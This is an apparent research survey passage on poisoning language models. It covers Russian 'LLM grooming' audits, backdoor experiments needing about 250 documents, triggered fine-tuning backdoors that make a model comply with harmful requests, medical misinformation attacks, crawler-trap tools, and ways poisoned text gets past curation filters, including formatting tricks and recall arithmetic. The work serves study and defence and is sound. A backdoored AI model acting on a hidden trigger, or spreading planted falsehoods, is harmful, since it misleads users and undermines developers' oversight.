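An outsider can also publish an enormous number of pages and wait for crawlers to find them. The best-known suspected case is the Pravda network, a group of pro-Russian websites that the French government agency VIGINUM exposed in February 2024 under the name Portal Kombat. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), a report on a multilingual model, puts the network's size at over 190 sites.

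*A Well-funded Moscow-based Global ‘News’ Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools* (Sadeghi and Blachez, 2025) puts the network's output at 3.6 million articles in 2024. Much of this is recycled. *Miliony zpráv jako potrava pro chatboty. Jak kremelská propaganda infikuje AI* (Centrum.cz) reports that the German broadcaster NDR analysed the network's German site and found that 80% of its sources were Telegram channels. That site had published over 800,000 articles in three years.

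The idea that these articles are meant for machines comes largely from the American Sunlight Project, a group that studies disinformation. Its *How many LLM users are exposed to Russian propaganda?* defines "LLM grooming" as mass-producing and duplicating false narratives online with the intent of manipulating what language models produce. The group inferred this intent from the design of the sites, which were so awkward for human readers that automated collection seemed the likelier purpose. Sadeghi and Blachez also cite a talk in which John Mark Dougan, an American propagandist based in Moscow, told Russian officials that spreading Russian narratives could "change worldwide AI". The talk is evidence that the idea was circulating, but not that the network's operators had adopted it.

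In an audit for NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, Sadeghi and Blachez tested ten leading chatbots on false claims that the network had spread. The chatbots repeated the claims in 33.5% of answers, debunked them in 48.2%, and gave no clear verdict in 18.2%, according to The Decoder's *Russian fake news network floods western AI chatbots with millions of propaganda*.

In *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) criticise the audit because NewsGuard did not publish its full set of prompts or its rules for classifying answers, and because it used obscure prompts designed to get past safety filters. They also object that NewsGuard mixed answers that repeated a claim with answers that flagged it as disinformation. The Decoder's breakdown suggests that NewsGuard did try to separate these, but outsiders cannot check how well without the rules.

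Alyukov and colleagues ran their own audit in April 2025, putting 13 prompts to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok four times in Manchester and four times in Bern. Of the 416 answers, 21 (5%) supported the false claim. Thirty-four (8%) cited a Pravda site, but only four of those used the link to support the claim. All 34 citations came from narrowly worded prompts about details that mainstream media had hardly covered, and none from prompts about widely debunked stories.

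Alyukov and colleagues conclude that the cause is mostly "data voids", topics with so little reliable material that a search returns whatever there is. This explanation is more compatible with deliberate flooding than their title suggests, because a network that publishes thousands of articles on obscure subjects is well placed to fill such voids. Alyukov and colleagues also accept that somebody may create a void on purpose. Their results do count against the stronger claim that the network has changed how chatbots answer questions about the war in general.

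### Influence through training or through live search

Many chatbots search the web when a user asks a question and add the results to the model's input. A Pravda article can shape an answer this way even if it was never in a training corpus. As with prompt injection, the effect ends when the article is no longer in the input. A claim learned in training, however, stays in the weights, so the model could repeat it with search switched off and would have no particular page to cite.

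Sadeghi and Blachez do not distinguish between text in a chatbot's training data and text it retrieves through search. They write that the network infiltrates chatbots' "retrieved data", and then that it floods both search results and web crawlers. Several later audits mainly measure citations, which are mostly evidence of search.

For the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a research group on extremism and disinformation, Maristany de las Casas (2025) examined 300 answers from four chatbots in five languages in *Talking points*. About 18% of the answers cited sources attributed to the Russian state, ranging from 11% for neutral questions to 24% for questions that demanded evidence for a pro-Russian view. Only two links led to the Pravda network. Maristany de las Casas says that limited access to data makes it impossible to tell whether grooming is happening on a large scale. In a later test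 by NDR, chatbots cited the network in response to two of 30 queries, as Centrum.cz reports.

The largest audit from 2026, *LLM grooming, measured* (Bergmanis-Korāts, Tampere and Fillies, 2026), also points to search. It collected 18,263 answers from four AI assistants about that year's Latvian parliamentary election. In Russian, 34.6% of answers cited sources that hostile states own or influence, compared with 9.8% in English and 4.0% in Latvian. The share did not rise as the election approached. The paper attributes the differences between languages mainly to how the assistants retrieve sources. A question in Russian presumably brings up more Russian-language sites. Maristany de las Casas may have found little difference between languages because Russian was not among the five tested.

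Two other audits from 2026 report high rates of repetition. *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026), by the Global Disinformation Index (GDI), reports that Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large each repeated contested or false claims from pro-Kremlin sites in about 70% of 128 answers. GDI chose topics with almost no mainstream coverage, so the difference between its 70% and the 5% reported by Alyukov and colleagues does not show that chatbots have become worse. GDI says the models found the claims through search.

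The British think tank Demos analysed 3,000 answers from five models about claims from a Russian outlet under EU sanctions. According to InternetUA's *Дослідження* (2026), about one answer in six supported the claims, 31% used them without mentioning their source, and 52% rebutted them. Demos warns of "RAG poisoning", in which an attacker plants false material on sites that look trustworthy so that chatbots will find it. The attack targets retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), where a model is given search results to work from, so it doesn't require changing any training data.

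The American Sunlight Project estimates that chatbots give users in the European Union at least 500,000 Russian-influenced answers about Ukraine a month. It multiplied survey figures on chatbot use by population, by Ukraine's share of Google searches and by further estimates, so an error in any of these carries through to the total. The estimate does not show whether the influence came from training.

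In the audit by Alyukov and colleagues, Gemini gave 14 of the 21 answers that supported a false claim, while nearly all the links to the Pravda network came from Copilot. Most of the support for false claims therefore came without a link to the network. Gemini may have learned the claims in training, but it may also have used search results that it did not list, or made a mistake.

The amount of text the network publishes doesn't by itself show that it influences models. Centrum.cz cites the finding about 250 documents to show how little text is needed, but that finding concerned backdoors. Changing a model's view of the war in Ukraine would be a different kind of attack, belief manipulation. Removing duplicates would also eliminate many of the recycled articles, although translations would count as new text. The risk is probably greater for models in smaller languages, where there is less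 other text to outweigh the propaganda.

Auditors could run better tests by questioning models with search switched off and comparing models trained before and after the network began publishing. They could also check the corpora directly. FineWeb, for example, keeps page addresses, so anyone can count the pages from the network's domains. Such a count would show whether the articles entered the corpus, which chatbot citations cannot establish.

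At least one developer has acted without waiting for proof. *TildeOpen LLM* describes excluding domains under EU sanctions, including the Pravda network, and filtering the remaining Russian-language text by topic. Its developers knew of no earlier language model for which this had been done. Blocking domains does not catch text that has been copied to other sites. Maristany de las Casas found ChatGPT citing an article from the Russian state outlet RT that an Azerbaijani site had reposted. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025) describes Wikipedia articles that cite Pravda sites as sources, and a claim taken from one of those sites reaches a corpus under Wikipedia's address.

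## How much poisoned text does it take to change a model?

An outsider who gets a few pages into a corpus of billions may not change the model. Until 2025, researchers mostly assumed that a poisoner had to control a fixed share of the corpus. In a 2024 experiment, for example, Zhang and colleagues poisoned 0.1% of the training data. A fixed share becomes harder to supply as corpora grow. At 1,680 tokens per document, 0.1% is about 3,600 documents in a corpus of 6 billion tokens and about 155,000 in one of 260 billion. If the assumption were right, the models trained on the most text would be the hardest to poison.

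Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*. They point out that Zhang and colleagues had trained models of every size on the same amount of text, so a given share of poisoned documents was always the same number of documents. The experiment therefore could not show whether the share or the number mattered.

### 250 documents in corpora of different sizes

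Souly and colleagues, who include researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, trained models from scratch in four sizes, ranging from 600 million to 13 billion parameters (weights). They trained each size on about 20 tokens per parameter, which earlier research had found to be the best use of a fixed amount of computing power. They also trained the two smaller sizes, 600 million and 2 billion, on half and twice as many tokens. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the training data and ran every combination with three random seeds, for 72 models in total.

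Each poisoned document had some ordinary text, then the trigger, then randomly chosen tokens. The attack was meant to make the model write normally until the trigger appears and then produce nonsense. Researchers call this a denial-of-service backdoor, because it makes the model useless for any prompt that contains the trigger. Souly and colleagues chose it because they could measure it during pre-training. At that stage they could not have measured a backdoor that makes a model comply with harmful requests, because a model that has not yet learned to refuse will comply anyway.

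To measure success, the researchers had each model continue 300 passages it had not seen in training, with and without the trigger at the end, and compared the perplexity of the two sets of continuations. Perplexity measures how hard a text is to predict, and it is very high for random tokens. The continuations without the trigger served as the control, so a model that simply wrote badly would not count as backdoored. If the trigger increased perplexity by more than 50, the text was visibly degraded.

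With 250 or 500 poisoned documents, the increase exceeded 200 by the end of training at every model size. With 100, the attack failed. The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contained 420,000 tokens. Dividing that by the size of each corpus gives the poison rate in tokens:

| Corpus | Size in tokens | Share taken up by 250 documents | Roughly one poisoned token in |
|---|---|---|---|
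| 600M model, half the usual data | 6 billion | 0.007% | 14,000 |
| 600M model, usual data | 12 billion | 0.0035% | 29,000 |
| 13B model, usual data | 260 billion | 0.00016% | 620,000 |

The poisoned share falls by a factor of 43 from the first row to the last, while the attack works about equally well. The backdoor also appeared at a similar point in training for all model sizes, especially with 500 documents. Halfway through training, for example, every model had seen about the same number of poisoned documents but very different amounts of clean text.

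A second set of experiments used a different backdoor, which makes a model switch from English to German. Training many more models from scratch would have been expensive, so the team resumed training from published intermediate versions of Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters. They varied the poison rate from 0.1% to 5% of training samples. Models trained on the same number of poisoned samples again had similar attack success rates, whatever the poison rate.

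The team also checked that the backdoor was specific. The poisoned models did not switch language without the trigger. They sometimes did so for a phrase that resembled it, but further training on clean data largely stopped this. On seven standard tests of knowledge and reasoning, a poisoned model scored within one percentage point of the original.

The arrangement of the poisoned samples did make some difference. A training program processes samples in batches and adjusts the model's weights once per batch. When Souly and colleagues packed many poisoned samples into each batch, the model needed more of them to learn the backdoor. They hypothesize that the model needs a certain number of successive adjustments, so fifty poisoned samples in one batch would have less effect than fifty spread over many. The arrangement would matter little for poisoned text from the web, because it would normally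 be scattered thinly through a large corpus.

### The same pattern in fine-tuning

The third set of experiments tested supervised fine-tuning, which uses far smaller datasets. The team could test a more harmful backdoor because the models had already learned to refuse harmful requests. They fine-tuned Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on three kinds of example: ordinary questions with ordinary answers, harmful questions with refusals, and harmful questions that contained the trigger and had compliant answers. The last two kinds were always equal in number. Increasing the ordinary data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples hardly changed how many poisoned examples the attack needed.

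They repeated the test on GPT-3.5-turbo through OpenAI's public fine-tuning service. For the switch to German, the attack success rate passed 80% with 50 to 90 poisoned examples, whether the dataset had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples. Ninety examples are 9% of the smallest dataset and 0.09% of the largest.

Souly and colleagues fitted a formula to these results:

attack success rate ≈ (2/*n*)^(0.9^*k*)

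where *n* is the size of the dataset and *k* the number of poisoned examples. With no poison, the rate is 2/*n*, which is close to zero. As *k* grows, the outer exponent shrinks towards zero and the rate approaches 1. Solving for *k* shows that a dataset of 100,000 examples needs only about a sixth more poison than one of 1,000 to reach 80%. So the number is not quite constant, but it grows extremely slowly. The formula is useful only for such comparisons, since its rounded constants give lower counts than the experiments did, and Souly and colleagues warn that other formulas could fit the same data.

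The learning rate, which sets how far each adjustment moves the weights, had a much larger effect than the size of the dataset. Lowering the rate by a factor of 16 raised the number of poisoned examples needed for 80% success from 20 to 90.

### How far the result reaches

A popular version of this finding is that 250 documents can permanently corrupt any model. The experiments support a much narrower claim.

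First, the figure of 250 applies to one attack, the nonsense backdoor. "Near-constant" means that the number stays about the same as the corpus grows, but it can still differ a great deal between backdoors. In one of the Pythia experiments, the switch to German became reliable after about four batches of only poisoned samples, or roughly 4,100 samples at 1,024 per batch. The low learning rate and dense packing probably both raised that number. Even for the nonsense backdoor, 250 may not be the minimum, because the team tested nothing between 100, which failed, and 250.

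"Any model" also goes well beyond the evidence. The largest corpus in the study had 260 billion tokens. The final mix for Olmo 3 has about 5.9 trillion, more than 20 times as many, and 250 such documents would make up about 0.000007% of them. The pattern may well continue at that scale, since it showed no sign of weakening over the tested range, but that is an extrapolation. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) adds that the largest tested model was much smaller than the leading commercial models, many of which have a different internal design.

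The poisoned models behaved normally until someone supplied the trigger, so "corrupt" is misleading because it suggests general damage. "Permanently" is also misleading, because Souly and colleagues found that further clean training slowly weakened the backdoor, and that training meant to correct the behaviour almost removed it from Pythia. The figure of 250 includes only documents that have already got past the crawler and the filters.

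The most important limit is that the behaviours tested were simple. Producing nonsense requires no knowledge and no judgement about the situation. Switching to German is somewhat harder, since the output still has to make sense, but a trained model already has most of the ability it needs. Souly and colleagues leave open whether more complex behaviour needs more poison. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence that it does. In that study, 2,500 documents made an agent run a planted command on only 1.4% of the prompts with the trigger. The exact figure means little because it comes from a single training run, but the effect was far weaker than in the nonsense experiment, which used only 250 documents.

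Within these limits, the finding overturns the idea that dilution protects large corpora. Souly and colleagues also argue that attacks become easier as corpora grow. A larger corpus covers more of the web, so any one planted page is more likely to be included, while the number of pages the attacker needs stays about the same.

### Why the number might matter more than the share

Souly and colleagues offer one possible explanation. Larger models train on more clean text, which might dilute the poison, but they also learn more from each example, and the two effects might cancel out. Their own data suggest that this explanation is incomplete, because the attack worked about equally well when they kept the model the same and varied only the amount of clean text, over a fourfold range. So dilution seems to be weak even when the model does not get larger.

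A simple calculation suggests why. Pre-training pushes the model to predict whatever usually comes next in its corpus. Let ε be the poisoned share of the corpus, and let *a* and *b* be how often the trigger occurs in poisoned and in clean text. Of all the places where the trigger occurs, the fraction that come from poisoned text is

ε*a* / (ε*a* + (1 − ε)*b*).

If the trigger is a string that nobody else writes, *b* is zero and the fraction is 1, however small ε is. Every example the model sees of what follows the trigger is then poisoned, and no clean text contradicts it. The attack's success would depend on whether the model has seen enough examples to learn the rule, not on the share. This is only a hypothesis about real training, which stops long before a model has learned everything in its corpus. It also doesn't explain why 250 documents were enough and 100 were not.

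The same calculation gives a different answer when there is no trigger. Suppose someone plants 250 pages with the wrong year for the opening of the history society's bridge. Honest pages also give a year for the opening, so *b* is no longer zero. With ten honest pages, 96% of the pages that give a year are false, but with 25,000, only 1% are. On this reasoning, belief manipulation depends on the poisoned share of the text *on that topic* and hardly at all on the size of the whole corpus. Obscure subjects would be easy to poison and well-covered ones hard, much as in the data voids that Alyukov and colleagues describe for search.

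Clean text can even strengthen a backdoor. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba, on 5,000 poisoned examples. Each one was a request for a list of numbers that mentioned a certain first name, and the answer came from a copy of the model under instructions to reply in German. The lists themselves contained no German. (A model trained on the output of a copy of itself can pick up the copy's habits even from unrelated data, an effect known as subliminal learning.)

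The model never answered in German when trained on these examples alone. Clarke and colleagues then added 100,000 clean lists, which the same model had written without the instruction and which mentioned other names or none. After this, 72% of its answers to prompts with the chosen name were in German, and none of its other answers were. Longer training on the poisoned examples did not have this effect, and using twenty times as many of them without clean ones led to German in at most 4% of answers.

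Clarke and colleagues explain this with a simple statistical model. In the poisoned examples, the name and the task always occur together, so the examples don't show which of them goes with German, and training the language model on them favours the task. Clean examples of the same task without German rule out the task, which leaves the name as the trigger. The effect therefore depends on clean data that closely resembles the poison, and unrelated instruction data weakened the effect.

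The number of poisoned examples still matters. In another experiment, the team trained Google's Gemma-3-4b-it on bird names no longer in use, again with a chosen first name in the prompt. With 600 such examples and 20,000 clean ones, 77.3% of the model's answers to prompts with that name read like 19th-century writing. With 100 poisoned examples and the same total, the share was 7.7%. So the attack needed a minimum number of poisoned examples, as in the work of Souly and colleagues, but above that number its success depended on the clean data.

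When fine-tuning Llama, Souly and colleagues matched every poisoned example with a harmful question that lacked the trigger and was answered with a refusal. Clarke and colleagues found this kind of contrast very effective, so it may explain part of the attack's success. An attacker who could add only the poisoned examples might need more of them, though the developer's own safety data might provide the same contrast.

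### Harm that grows with the share

Clean text does counteract the poison in attacks that have no trigger. Graf and colleagues planted comments that favoured one company or product over another, then measured how often a model preferred the favoured one. A model with 65 million parameters did so 55.3% of the time without poison, 58.3% when the comments made up 0.001% of the training tokens, 64.8% at 0.01%, and 73.9% at 0.1%.

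The results show that belief manipulation is a matter of degree, with no sharp threshold like the one between 100 and 250 documents. The smallest dose moved this model by only three percentage points, and a hundred times as much poison had about six times the effect. The results cannot show whether the share or the number of poisoned comments was responsible, because for a given corpus the two rise together.

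General damage to a model also depends on the dose. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, corrupted a part of the pre-training data at random and measured how much worse the model became at predicting clean text. They compared each model with a clean one of the same design that had trained on the same number of tokens. They used larger shares than researchers use for backdoors, and found that the damage approximately followed a power law:

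Δ ≈ *C*ε^*a*

Here Δ is the relative increase in perplexity on clean text, ε is the poisoned share of the tokens, and *C* and *a* are constants that the researchers fitted to the data. In the simplest theory, *a* should be 2, so halving the poisoned share would cut Δ to a quarter. A small poisoned share moves the weights by a distance proportional to ε. A fully trained clean model is at the lowest point of its error curve, where the curve is nearly flat, so Δ grows with the square of that distance.

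The measured exponent was not a whole number, and it changed with the size of the model and the length of training. Halder and colleagues show mathematically that a smooth theory of this kind cannot produce such an exponent. They propose that it comes from the rare examples in natural text, which contain much of what a model has to learn. A model that gives more weight to rare examples learns more from the clean ones but is also more influenced by the poisoned ones. They solved a simplified mathematical model in which this trade-off produces fractional exponents, and they treat its extension to real language models as a hypothesis.

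Their work studies sabotage, not backdoors, so it is compatible with the finding about 250 documents. In the simple theory, the training objective is an average over clean and poisoned text, weighted by their shares of the data, and more clean text protects the model. An attacker who wants to make a large model worse in general would therefore have to supply a lot of text, while a backdoor might need very little.

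### Medical misinformation

In medicine, belief manipulation can do harm without changing most of what a model says. *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (2025), a summary from the US health agency AHRQ, describes a simulated attack that Alber, Yang and colleagues reported in *Nature Medicine*. They planted false medical information in a popular training dataset and examined the resulting models.

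The dataset was The Pile, a mixed corpus that includes medical papers. According to Futurism's *Poison the AI Well*, the team generated 150,000 medical articles with AI within 24 hours. In one experiment, they replaced one million of 100 billion training tokens, or 0.001%, with about 2,000 articles of vaccine misinformation. Harmful content in the model's output rose by 4.8% compared with an unpoisoned model. TechSpot reports that over 7% of answers contained incorrect information at the same share of poisoned text. That rate includes mistakes an unpoisoned model would also have made, so the 4.8% increase is a better measure of the poison's effect, which is modest. Poisoned models also gave more harmful answers on medical subjects that the false articles had not covered.

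The attack with 2,000 articles used only 2.4 times as many tokens as the 250-document attack by Souly and colleagues, because the articles were short, at about 500 tokens each.

Alber and colleagues still assumed that an attack's success depends on the poisoned share of the training text. TechSpot quotes their estimate that a similar attack on Llama 2, a 70-billion-parameter model trained on 2 trillion tokens, would take 40,000 articles and cost less than $100. That is 20 times as many articles as the original 2,000, for 20 times as much training text. If the number needed were fixed, 2,000 would be enough. The calculation about the bridge suggests a third possibility, that the number depends on how much sound text about vaccines the larger corpus contains. Either number of articles is cheap to write, but getting 40,000 into a corpus is much harder than getting 2,000 in.

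The most popular open-source benchmarks for medical language models could not detect the poisoned models, according to NYU Langone, the New York medical centre where members of the team work. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions, and a model can answer nearly all of them correctly while still repeating a falsehood about a vaccine the questions don't mention. *Embracing Large Language Models for Medical Applications, Part II* concludes that good benchmark scores cannot serve as the main evidence of safety, and recommends checking a model's answers against biomedical knowledge bases.

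Alber and colleagues developed a check of this kind that compares the medical claims in a model's answers with a knowledge graph, a database of established relationships such as which drug treats which disease. Because the graph stores fixed relationships, the same claim always gets the same verdict, which is not guaranteed when a second language model does the checking. In a simulation, the check caught 91.9% of the harmful content from poisoned models in close to real time. This figure is the check's sensitivity and doesn't measure how often it would flag a correct answer. Checking answers also leaves the model itself unchanged, and it works only where someone maintains a reliable database of the facts, as in medicine. Most subjects in a pre-training corpus have no such database.

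## Why do filters let poisoned documents through?

Every curation pipeline discards most of the text it receives, but poisoned documents can still get through because developers designed the filters to select text that a model can learn from efficiently. False text can serve that purpose quite well. Removing poisoned documents before training would still be better than checking the model's answers afterwards.

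### What the common filters measure

Suppose someone copies the history society's page about its bridge, changes the opening year from 1847 to 1874, and posts the copy on another site. The table shows what the usual filters measure and how the altered copy would probably fare.

| Filter | What it measures | Result for the altered copy |
|---|---|---|
| Length and repetition rules | Numbers of words, symbols, repeated lines and common words such as "the" | Same as the original |
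| Language identification | Probability that the text is in a given language | Same as the original |
| Learned quality score | Resemblance to pages that people or another model rated highly | Almost the same as the original |
| Perplexity | How hard the text is for a language model to predict | Almost the same, since either year is plausible |
| Near-duplicate matching | Overlap with other documents in the corpus | Matches the original, so the pipeline keeps one of the two |

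None of these filters checks the year. Only near-duplicate matching compares the page with the rest of the corpus, and it could make things worse. Olmo 3's pipeline keeps the latest copy, so it might delete the society's page and leave the altered one.

The filters are also crude tests of quality. Many pipelines use rules of thumb from the training corpus of Gopher, an older language model. According to Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which describes an open-weight model, these rules at their usual settings would have removed 80% to 88% of the tokens in each of the company's three sets of technical web pages. That comes to about 1.8 trillion tokens the company wanted. It therefore sorted pages by subject first and wrote separate rules for mathematics, code, science and general English.

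A learned quality score depends on the examples it was trained on. Reflection AI tested two widely used public classifiers, from the DCLM and FineWeb-Edu corpora, on a small set of pages that its staff had picked as clearly good or clearly bad. DCLM's classifier ranked a random good page above a random bad one 65% of the time and FineWeb-Edu's 52%, compared with 50% for guessing. The company's own classifier reached 91%, but its training labels came from a language model working from a handwritten prompt. Judging whether a page is well written is much easier for such a model than checking facts such as the year a local bridge opened.

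Source code goes through similar checks. Reflection AI removes machine-generated files, long tables of digits, files with very long lines and files with too few letters. None of the steps it lists runs the code to see whether it works.

Some developers also limit near-duplicate matching on purpose. *MixtureVitae* (2025) describes keeping near-duplicates from different sources in a corpus built mostly from permissively licensed text. The FineWeb-Edu team had reported that removing near-duplicates across a whole dataset made their models worse.

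### Poison Fountain, Nepenthes and Iocaine

Most poisoning research uses attacks that the researchers designed themselves. In *Anti-AI in the Wild*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) instead tested filters on the output of tools that opponents of AI have deployed against crawlers. Their group, at the CISPA Helmholtz Center for Information Security, is separate from the Zhang and colleagues who ran the 2024 poisoning experiment.

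Poison Fountain is a web service that produces text and code with deliberate errors. Participating website owners forward crawlers' requests to it, and it generates a new document for each request. Nepenthes is a crawler trap, or tarpit, which keeps crawlers busy with an endless series of linked pages. It fills the pages with text from a Markov chain, a simple program that chooses each word based on which words followed the previous ones in a source text. Short stretches read normally, but the page as a whole makes no sense. Iocaine is another crawler trap, and its pages contain titles, links and strings of words but no article.

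Zhang and colleagues collected 2,000 responses from Poison Fountain's live service in August 2026. They ran Iocaine on their own computers to generate 2,000 pages, and rebuilt Nepenthes's page generator to produce 4,000 more, half from a model of old books and half from a model of web text.

Three members of the team then read 322 of the Poison Fountain documents. They called a document defective if it used a software function that doesn't exist, misused a real one, stated a false fact or contained broken logic. They agreed with each other almost perfectly, and found defects in 109 of 164 code documents (66.5%) and 110 of 158 text documents (69.6%). One program swapped two branches of a condition, so it would record data as missing whenever the data was present. A baseball report named a team that doesn't exist.

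The team did not audit ordinary code in the same way. Ordinary code has bugs too, so the audit doesn't show how much worse Poison Fountain's code is than the code developers already collect.

Language models could not replace the human readers. Zhang and colleagues gave six models the same instructions as the readers and measured their agreement with the human verdicts on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The best model scored 0.57, while the human readers' agreement with one another was 0.92. GPT-5.4-mini flagged 64.6% of the documents, close to the overall human figure of 68.0%, but it often chose different ones, which an audit that only counted defects would have missed.

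### Survival in four curation pipelines

The team reproduced four published pipelines. One of them, StarCoder2's pipeline for code, kept 93.6% of the Poison Fountain code and 95.0% of unfiltered source files from GitHub. Of the audited programs it kept, 65.2% were defective, almost the same share as before filtering. The pipeline roughly tests whether code is valid in form, and 99.7% of Poison Fountain's code follows the grammar of its programming language.

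StarCoder2's developers took their code from repositories rather than crawled web pages, so someone would have to upload Poison Fountain's output to a repository before it could enter such a corpus. Zhang and colleagues mention a tool that already automates these uploads.

The other three pipelines are for web text, and their results varied much more:

| Share of documents kept | FineWeb | C4 | DCLM |
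|---|---|---|---|
| Poison Fountain text | 13.0% | 50.8% | 0.1% |
| Nepenthes, from old books | 5.6% | 3.6% | 2.0% |
| Nepenthes, from web text | 6.7% | 3.6% | 2.0% |
| Iocaine | 0.0% | 3.8% | 0.0% |
| Unfiltered pages from Common Crawl | 8.7% | 15.3% | 0.2% |
| Real technical documentation | 0.3% | 55.3% | 0.2% |

The FineWeb and C4 pipelines kept a larger share of Poison Fountain text than of ordinary crawled pages, largely because most crawled pages are not in English. Among ordinary pages that passed the language check, FineWeb's pipeline kept 33.2% and C4's kept 46.8%. By this fairer comparison, FineWeb's filters removed a larger share of the poison than of ordinary text, but C4's did not.

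Even FineWeb's pipeline removes Poison Fountain text mostly for reasons unrelated to its errors. Most of the text imitates technical documentation, and a single rule on the share of words that contain letters accounts for 97.2% of the removals. Genuine documentation often breaks the same rule, and the pipeline kept even less of it than of the imitation. A developer who relaxes such rules to keep genuine technical pages, as Reflection AI did, may therefore also let in more of the imitation. Nobody has tested this, and other filters might remove the additional text.

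DCLM's pipeline removed nearly everything, including 98.8% of a sample from the finished FineWeb corpus, so its low pass rates for poisoned text are weak evidence that it can recognise poison. When Zhang and colleagues ran its quality classifier alone, 42.6% of the Poison Fountain text scored high enough to keep, against 11.2% of ordinary English pages. The share was 89.7% for Iocaine's strings of words, though earlier filters in the pipeline had removed them all. Poison Fountain also scored better than FineWeb on perplexity, with a median of 31 against 42, meaning its text was easier to predict.

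Formatting can matter more than content. Researchers rebuilt the page layout of a blogger's crawler trap and filled it with nonsense from a Markov chain. A trivial formatting change raised the nonsense text's survival rate in FineWeb's pipeline from 16.4% to 91.9%.

Poison Fountain's developer never showed that its output harms a model, so Zhang and colleagues also tested three published attacks with a demonstrated effect. They ran each poisoned document and its clean original through the same filters. Pass rates for the poisoned and clean versions differed by at most 6.4 percentage points, and in some cases the poisoned versions passed more often.

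### Captures in Common Crawl and FineWeb

Some of this material has already reached public archives. Zhang and colleagues gathered eight web addresses that Reddit users had disclosed as serving such output, and checked what Common Crawl had saved from each. Between January and June 2026, Common Crawl stored 564 distinct documents from three of the addresses: 495 from a Nepenthes maze, 55 from the blogger's trap and 14 from Poison Fountain. The tools' developers run all three.

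Two sites run by Iocaine's developer supplied another 4,353 documents. The researchers excluded these documents from the total because no Reddit post in their data disclosed the sites. The total of 564 therefore includes only documents from sites disclosed in those posts, and the archive probably holds more.

No content from the other five addresses reached the archive. For example, one blocks AI crawlers, and another builds its pages in the visitor's browser, so Common Crawl saves them empty.

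A page in the archive must still pass filters before it enters a training corpus. FineWeb covers crawls up to June 2025, before Poison Fountain existed, so of the three addresses only the Nepenthes maze could appear in it. Zhang and colleagues searched two of FineWeb's monthly crawls, which hold more than 443 million documents, and found one page from the maze. Its timestamp matches Common Crawl's capture to the second. FineWeb's language filter rated the page as English with 98.5% confidence, correctly, because the words are English even though the sentences make no sense. Common Crawl captured 36 pages of the maze in those two months, and the team's reproduced pipeline predicts that about one of them would pass.

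The team did not train any model on these captures, so their effect is untested. One page among 443 million is unlikely to have any effect, and Poison Fountain's 14 documents are far fewer than the 250 that Souly and colleagues needed to create a backdoor.

Poison Fountain's output is also a different kind of poisoning from a backdoor. No defect that the readers confirmed occurred twice in the 2,000 responses, so a model would not be trained repeatedly on the same false claim. The output is closer to the random corruption that Halder and colleagues studied, so the service would probably have to supply a great deal of text to make a large model noticeably worse.

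The fabricated details are also hard to trace because they don't repeat. A developer who finds one cannot find the rest by searching the corpus for it. The team tried flagging names in programs if they did not appear in a reference list of real code, but this wrongly flagged 61.5% of genuine names because programmers constantly invent new ones.

### Recall and false alarms

Even a filter that could recognise poison would have to find very few documents among very many. Suppose a corpus has a billion documents and 25,000 of them are poisoned. A filter has 99% recall, meaning that it removes 99% of the poisoned documents, and it wrongly removes 0.1% of the clean ones. Then:

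- poisoned documents left: 25,000 × 0.01 = 250
- clean documents removed: 999,975,000 × 0.001 ≈ 1,000,000

The 250 documents that remain would be enough for the nonsense backdoor in the experiments by Souly and colleagues. Their attack failed with 100 documents, but the filter would need a recall of 99.6% to leave that few. The attacker could cancel that improvement by planting two and a half times as many documents.

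Losing a million clean documents matters little, since they are only a thousandth of the corpus, but it makes an attack hard to detect from the filter's results. The filter would remove a million documents even if the corpus had no poison in it, and with the poison it removes about 1,025,000. Of these, 24,750, or 2.4%, are poisoned, so an investigator would have to read about 40 clean documents for every poisoned one.

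The calculation also assumes that every poisoned document is equally likely to be caught. Attackers who can run the filter themselves will plant documents that pass it, so its recall on their documents could be far below 99%.

### Poison without the target behaviour

Searching the corpus for the behaviour that an attacker wants to teach works only if the behaviour appears there. In indirect poisoning it doesn't, as *Winter Soldier* (Bouaziz, Usunier and colleagues, 2025; presented at ICLR 2026) demonstrated for pre-training.

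They wanted a way for the owner of a dataset to find out whether someone else had trained a model on it. The owner chooses a secret prompt and a secret response, both of them random sequences of tokens, and leaves them out of the dataset. Next, the owner uses another model to calculate how training on that secret pair would adjust the weights. This set of adjustments follows from the pair's gradient. The owner then searches for different texts whose gradients point in nearly the same direction, by maximising

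cos(*g*<sub>secret</sub>, *g*<sub>poison</sub>),

where *g*<sub>secret</sub> is the gradient of the secret response given its prompt and *g*<sub>poison</sub> is the gradient of the planted text. The cosine is 1 when the two point in exactly the same direction. A model that trains on enough of these texts moves towards the secret response without ever having seen it.

Bouaziz and colleagues trained models with 135 million to 1.4 billion parameters on 5 to 10 billion tokens. To test a model, they gave it the secret prompt and checked whether the tokens of the secret response were among its most likely predictions. With less than 0.005% of the tokens poisoned, the largest model matched the response so closely that an unpoisoned model would have had a probability below 10<sup>−55</sup> of doing so by chance. The poisoned models did about as well as clean ones on standard benchmarks.

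Searching the corpus for the secret prompt or response would find nothing. But the planted texts were jumbles of unrelated words, and a public quality classifier from NVIDIA rated them all as low quality, so ordinary filters may be a good defence against this version of the attack. Bouaziz and colleagues think a perplexity filter would work too, but they report only the poison's average perplexity, 8.6, and give no figure for clean text. The attacker also needs to know the target model's tokeniser and architecture and to have a trained model of their own. Bouaziz and colleagues warn that later versions might read more naturally.

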